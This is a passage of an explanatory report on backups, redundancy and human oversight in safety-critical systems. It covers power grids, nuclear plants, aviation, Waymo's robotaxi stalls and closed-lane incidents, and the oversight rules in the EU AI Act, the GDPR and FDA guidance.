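Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any one line, transformer or power station. They call this N−1, because a grid with N elements must still work when one is missing. Suppose two lines feed a city, and each can carry 1,000 megawatts. If both carry 800 and one fails, the other must carry 1,600, so it overloads and disconnects too. Operators therefore limit the two lines together to 1,000 megawatts, which leaves half of their capacity unused on an ordinary day. N−1 does not protect against a storm that brings down both lines at once.

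People are too slow to isolate a fault on a power grid, so protective relays do it. A relay measures the current and voltage itself and opens a circuit breaker without waiting for the control room. Refineries and chemical plants also separate control from protection. One system adjusts the valves during normal operation, and another, with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts the process down if the pressure passes a limit.

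A separate safety system can fail without anyone noticing, because it rarely has to act. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the supplier had not explained this to the site operator. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

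To stay safe, a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. Just after shutdown, it still produces about 6 per cent of its full heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, and diesel generators started when the grid supply failed. The tsunami then flooded almost all the generators, and three reactors melted down.

Manual operation is often the last resort. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies employed people who knew how to use them. North American standards require grid operators to have backup control facilities that don't depend on the main control centre.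 Operators must be able to switch to the backup within two hours, and must run it for at least two hours every year as a test.

### Where AI advises and where it acts

Many of the AI systems in these industries only give advice. Britain's grid operator uses solar power forecasts that a learned model makes from satellite images. Water companies use models that locate leaks from the sound of the pipes. Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California use generative AI to search its technical documents. A bad forecast can still lead a grid operator to schedule too little power, but grids already keep reserves for such errors.

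Other systems control equipment directly. In 2018, Google let a learned system run the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes the system chose new settings, and the local control system checked them against limits set by the operators. Staff could take over at any time, and the older rule-based control remained as a fallback. The stakes were lower than in a power station, but the arrangement shows how safeguards can be built around a learned system in a plant that can't stop.

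In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ACSC and seven partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance places predictive models mostly in sensors, controllers and supervisory systems, and language models mostly in business offices, working on exported data. Some controllers already run small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a safe state. The guidance lists established and potential uses together, so it doesn't show how common any of them is.

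The agencies' firmest advice concerns language models, which they think "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. For other AI, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend

- limiting active control of equipment by AI unless a person is in the loop;
- making every process that uses AI able to revert to conventional automation or manual control;
- deciding in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before the plant switches back; and
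- sending data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection into the control network.

One example of this approach is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The model can read the plant's data but cannot change anything. A false alarm may lead staff to replace a part too early. A missed failure leaves the plant no worse off than it would have been without the model, provided staff have kept up their ordinary inspections.

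The agencies also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, trouble can escalate before an operator notices. A person can approve a maintenance schedule or a slow temperature change, but functions that act as fast as a relay need conventional automation as a fallback. The guidance is voluntary and includes no measurements of how well its recommendations work.

Nuclear regulators seem to take a similar view. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its 2024 assessment of gaps in its rules, expects physics-based models in safety-related roles. The assessment lists difficulties with learned models, including rare inputs, changes in the data and the lack of a trusted answer to test against. In 2026 the commission proposed a rule for very small reactors that anticipates autonomous operation. Autonomous operation doesn't require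 a learned controller, since conventional software can also run a reactor without staff. Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company whose product subordinates learned models to validated physics, so they have an interest in presenting regulators as agreeing with them.

The North American grid standards address backup indirectly, by requiring certified people to be in charge of real-time operation, whatever advisory software they use.

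### Two copies of the same software

A backup that runs the same software as the main system protects against broken hardware but not software faults. On 28 August 2023, the British air traffic control company NATS received a flight plan that contained two waypoints with the same name, thousands of miles apart. Its software could not process the plan and shut down as a precaution. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, which was much slower, and the resulting delays and cancellations affected more than 700,000 passengers.

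Two identical copies of a system fail on the same inputs, so the probability that both fail on an input is the same as the probability that one does. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience with digital nuclear controls, where the main concern about common-cause failures (several components failing for the same reason) was faults present in every copy. The usual defence is to make the copies different. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two kinds of flight-control computer with different processors and separately written software.

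Even different computers can fail together if they receive the same wrong information. In 2009, ice blocked the three speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic at the same time. All three were of the same type. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings disagreed, leaving the pilots as the backup. They had to fly by hand with unreliable readings from the same sensors, which they had hardly practised at that altitude. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

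In its guidance on learned components, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first considers how much authority the system has, distinguishing AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and more advanced automation. Grosvenor and colleagues find that guidance from EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) follows the same pattern of an independently designed monitor, hard limits and a person who supervises. This is close to the Simplex architecture.

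SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard on how to develop AI for aircraft. It was still unfinished in 2026, so manufacturers don't yet have a settled process to follow. The FAA has been cautious with its first use of AI, an airspace management system introduced in September 2026. Air traffic controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

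### Hundreds of cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks remote staff for confirmation before a car crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delayed answers added to the congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars.

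Waymo (2026), in a filing with California's utilities regulator, reports that the first signals failed at about noon and caused few problems. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to retrieve it. Some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than dark signals.

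*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The agency counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came in between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not clear the cars from the road. The true number of incidents is probably higher, since staff were too busy to record them all.

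Waymo's crash statistics compare well with those of human drivers, but they don't include the robotaxi stalls after the San Francisco power outage or their effects. A stationary car may have been safe for its passengers, but it was not safe for the patient waiting for the ambulance. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, he argues that stopping to request help becomes a problem when thousands of cars do it.

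Waymo's human backup was a bottleneck for both its cars and emergency crews. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed the hotline. So emergency crews had the most trouble getting a car moved when the most cars were in the way. There had been a warning in June 2025, when five calls from dispatchers brought no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

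Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) put this backup at about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That number alone doesn't explain the backlog, because 7,000 crossings over eleven hours come to about 11 a minute, which 70 people could handle if each answer took a minute or two. The requests must have bunched together, taken unusually long or reached far fewer than 70 people. Waymo's accounts don't give the number of requests or the number of staff answering them.

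The power cut may also have weakened the backup directly. It knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and cars need a connection to reach remote staff. Waymo's facilities also lost power, so the company began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm.

Waiting times can rise faster than fleet size. Suppose ten staff can each answer one request a minute, and every car needs an answer after each 20 minutes of driving. With 100 cars, about five requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. With 300 cars, the staff can still answer only ten requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 30 minutes. It drives for 20 of those minutes and stands still for 10. With 600 cars, each gets an answer once an hour and stands still for 40 minutes, four times as long as with 300 cars.

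Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and a way to mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also means fewer human checks in the unusual conditions the company introduced them for. Whether that is safe depends partly on how often staff had told a car not to cross, and Waymo's accounts don't include that figure either.

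### Cars that drove into closed lanes

During the power cut, the software detected its own uncertainty and stopped the cars too readily, but on freeways in 2026 it often failed to detect that anything was wrong.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. It also arranged for remote staff to do more if a car entered a construction zone.

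*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In three of them, cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. The June update had clearly not ended such errors, but we can't tell whether it had made them rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

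California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after corrections made in response to those in May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

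The company also issued two recalls that month, which seem to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these, but it had no permanent remedy by the end of November, so the cars stay off freeways. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the other recall, which followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

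Remote staff are a weak defence against errors like these. They answer requests from the cars but do not watch them continuously, so nothing prompts a car to contact them when it fails to recognise a closure. More staff would have shortened the queues in December 2025, but would not have helped where cars sent no request.

The cars also tended to enter closed lanes in groups. Human drivers make this mistake too, but their habits vary. When every car runs the same software, a layout of cones that causes an error in one is likely to cause the same error in the next.

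Stopping would not have fully solved the problem on the freeway either, because it is dangerous to stop in a lane with moving traffic, and a car stopped in a construction zone may block workers or their vehicles. But driving on can be just as dangerous. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The designers therefore have to plan a fallback for each type of road. Keeping the cars off freeways works for now because passengers can still travel on city streets.

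### Separate, practised and large enough

A fallback and the mechanism that triggers it should not depend on the same inputs as the main system. A driverless car's cameras can miss the cones around a road closure, but the car could still stay out if the highway authority had sent the closure's location to the company. This would only cover planned roadworks, so emergency services also need a quick way to stop or move a car themselves, for example when a police officer stops traffic without notice. And if the link to remote staff runs over a phone network that fails in a power cut, the car needs a way to leave the traffic lane without that link.

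The fallback also needs regular practice. Take a safety switch that fails silently once in 50 years on average. If λ is its failure rate and T the time between tests, the chance that it is out of order when someone needs it is roughly

λ × T / 2

With a test every year, that comes to 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1 per cent. With a test every ten years, it is roughly 10 per cent. The formula is for equipment, but people also lose skills they don't use. Airline pilots practise engine failures in a simulator, usually every six months. San Francisco has asked the state to make driverless car companies write emergency plans and test them with the city's agencies, on paper and, where an agency requests it, on the road. An exercise with a hundred cars at dark signals might have revealed the queue before the power cut.

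Capacity is the hardest requirement to meet, because the backup has to handle everyone who needs it at once. Average demand is a poor guide to how much is needed. On an ordinary day, remote staff help a few cars in different places, and their idle time looks wasteful. SFMTA wants the requirements to grow with a company's fleet and service area. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about their remote staff, argues that cars with nobody behind the wheel need much stricter safeguards than cars with a human driver as backup.

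Companies can also reduce the peak in requests from cars instead of staffing for it. One person could confirm that the signals are out across a whole district, so that each car doesn't have to ask separately. A company could also withdraw its cars when the first signals fail, as long as the cars have somewhere to go. On 20 December, signals had been failing for about five hours before the requests became unmanageable.

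If none of this is enough, the remaining option is to run fewer cars. Grid operators with only two lines limit the load to what one line can carry. A regulator could similarly cap a company's driverless cars in a city at the number the company has shown, in an exercise, that it can clear from the streets when they all stop at once.

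## What do current rules require by way of oversight and backup?

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest legal duties on human oversight and backup, but they do not apply yet. They cover AI that the Act classes as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or has a listed use, such as hiring, policing or running a power supply. Other rules are narrower, like the court rules on checking citations, or voluntary, like the guidance for industrial plants.

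### Oversight and robustness in the AI Act

Article 14 of the Act (European Commission online text, with the 2026 amendments) requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The provider must enable these overseers to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

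Article 14 has a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty in these uses. The rule also allows both people to see the suggested match before they compare the faces, so the same wrong suggestion could mislead both.

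Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Redundancy "may" provide this resilience and "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a provider can choose other measures. The article sets no standard for how independent a backup must be, how often it must be tested or how much demand it must handle. Its wording doesn't rule out a second copy of the same software, like the one that shut down along with the main system at the air traffic control company NATS.

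One of the Act's explanatory recitals (in a copy published by the German firm DATUREX) describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something goes wrong. A safe interruption would not be enough for a power grid, which has to keep running.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the Official Journal of the European Union published in July 2026, postponed them:

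| Use of AI | Do Articles 14 and 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Helping a judge research and apply the law | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of an electricity supply | From 2 December 2027 |
| Scoring mammograms | From 2 August 2028 |
| Helping a lawyer draft a brief | No |
| Steering a driverless car | Not directly, because vehicle law covers it |

A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption could discourage improvements, because a hospital supplier that significantly redesigns an old model must then meet the new requirements.

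The amending regulation gives late standards as one of the main reasons for the delay. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. Authorities presume that a provider who follows these standards complies with the law. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, received its official reference in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists the standard on human oversight as still under development.

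The European standards bodies have tried to speed up work on AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if national members respond positively to a draft. The bodies then leave members' comments for the next version, so a known weakness could remain in the first one. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make sure that the standards bodies work more openly, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

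### What awareness of automation bias requires

The standard on human oversight will have to deal with a difficulty in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that Article 14 places the duty regarding automation bias on the provider, although the deployer controls much of what causes it. A software company can design the screen and write the instructions, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads, which affects how tired they are. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty under Article 26 to train and support overseers should therefore also cover automation bias, which that article doesn't mention.

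Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will just add a warning about automation bias to the instructions. A warning may do little, since even a 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's trial from flawed advice. They read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce the bias, not just inform people about it. No court has yet ruled on this reading.

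A regulator would find it hard to prove a breach. One missed error doesn't prove it, because even a checker who catches 80 per cent of errors misses one in five. For some decisions, people also disagree about the right answer. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, a hiring tool's provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If the tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. But the difference is one invitation, and a court applying discrimination law might not consider it unfair.

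They conclude that, for now, regulators would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the overseers' training or time stamps showing how long each decision took. This seems too pessimistic for tasks with known answers, where testers can plant errors and count how many the overseers catch. For the standards, they suggest a clause that ties providers' duties to the current state of research. They think it would be best to test every oversight arrangement, but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also describes setting a clear standard for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

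The EDPS adopts four conditions for human oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit their role. The AI Act covers the first three, at least on paper. The fourth is harder to legislate because it depends on what an employer rewards, as the targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme showed.

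### When human review removes other protections

Human involvement can also exempt a system from stricter rules, so it matters a great deal whether the review is genuine.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. These rules don't apply if a human makes the decision.

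Courts have looked at what the human does in practice. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no evidence that their involvement was more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

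How often people follow a system is useful evidence, but it can mislead. Northwell's radiologists agreed with their software on almost every scan but still caught many of its errors. A court would also need to know whether the reviewers examined separate evidence and what they did when the system was wrong. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to protect people accordingly. Its example is police in Durham, England, who made the final decisions but often followed an algorithm's estimate of a suspect's risk of reoffending.

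The GDPR rules may change. As of 1 July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the regulation still had to pass through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

US medical law has a similar exemption. Since 2016, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians has not counted as a medical device, so the FDA does not review it before sale. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, reissued in January 2026, recommends that developers explain in plain language what data and logic the software uses, how they validated it, and what information about the patient is missing. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify because clinicians have too little time to review the basis of a recommendation. The exemption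 also excludes all software that analyses medical images, so tools that read mammograms still count as medical devices.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version in one respect. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change may not make errors harder to catch, because the radiologists in Spitzer's study were more likely to follow wrong advice when it came as a list of possible diagnoses.

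A greater weakness is that the FDA's test covers only whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, not whether they do so or how many errors they catch. A developer could meet it with citations like those of CORA, the skin-disease system, without measuring whether the citations help or mislead clinicians.

The AI Act has an exemption of this kind too. A system with a listed purpose may escape the high-risk rules if, for example, it looks for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway the person making it. The exemption also removes the duty to address automation bias, along with the other high-risk duties.

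### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022. Some restricted decisions made without a person, some required that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments show people do poorly. Such policies may do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency can defend an unreliable risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the official can be blamed when that decision goes wrong.

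IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a similar problem. The EDPS reports that some of its recommendations were unsafe and that its providers assumed oncologists would catch the errors. But many didn't have time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and give evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they approved.

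Green's claim about people's abilities is too general, since Northwell's radiologists had a much better chance of catching errors than the Polish job-centre advisers. But this variation strengthens the case for his proposal, because the only way to know whether an arrangement works is to test it. A hospital could test its radiologists with seeded errors and rereadings, but a court would struggle to produce such evidence for a reoffending score, so under Green's proposal it might have to do without the score.

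Public approval makes the most sense for governments, which use algorithms on people who can't go elsewhere. For a private clinic or a carmaker, a regulator could require the same evidence without a public vote. Testing costs money and delays useful systems, so it would be reasonable to ask for more evidence where an undetected error does more harm.

### Accountability without a high catch rate

Even an overseer who misses most errors can be useful if people affected by a decision can appeal to them. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people, and routine review catches 20 of the errors. If half of the other 80 people appeal and reviewers correct 30 of those 40 decisions, 50 of the 100 errors are caught. On appeal, the applicant points out the error, so the reviewer doesn't have to find it among thousands of correct decisions. The applicant may also bring evidence the system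 never had, such as a payslip. A named official can also be required to give reasons and answer for the result.

An appeal helps only people who know something has gone wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system with a listed purpose helps make decisions about them, but a woman whose cancer the software missed has no reason to complain until she has symptoms. Appeals can also correct individual cases without changing the system. Australian tribunal members began to find Robodebt debts unlawful in 2017, but the scheme continued until 2019.

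When an automated system fails, the nearest human may also take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the Air France crash over the Atlantic, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot. The EDPS quotes Elish's warning that people are bad at having to "jump into an emergency situation at the last minute".

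The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is a less clear-cut case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly responsible, because she had not been watching the road. But US crash investigators criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Unlike the driver, Uber could have put a second person in the car or left the vehicle's original emergency braking switched on.

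Whether it is fair to blame an overseer depends on whether they had the time, evidence and authority to prevent the harm. The lawyers in *Mata* had all three, so the judge was right to hold them responsible for the invented cases. A job-centre adviser whose manager forbids overrides lacks the authority. Where software is used this way, a rule that requires a named overseer should also require naming the manager who sets the caseload and decides whether staff may overrule the software.
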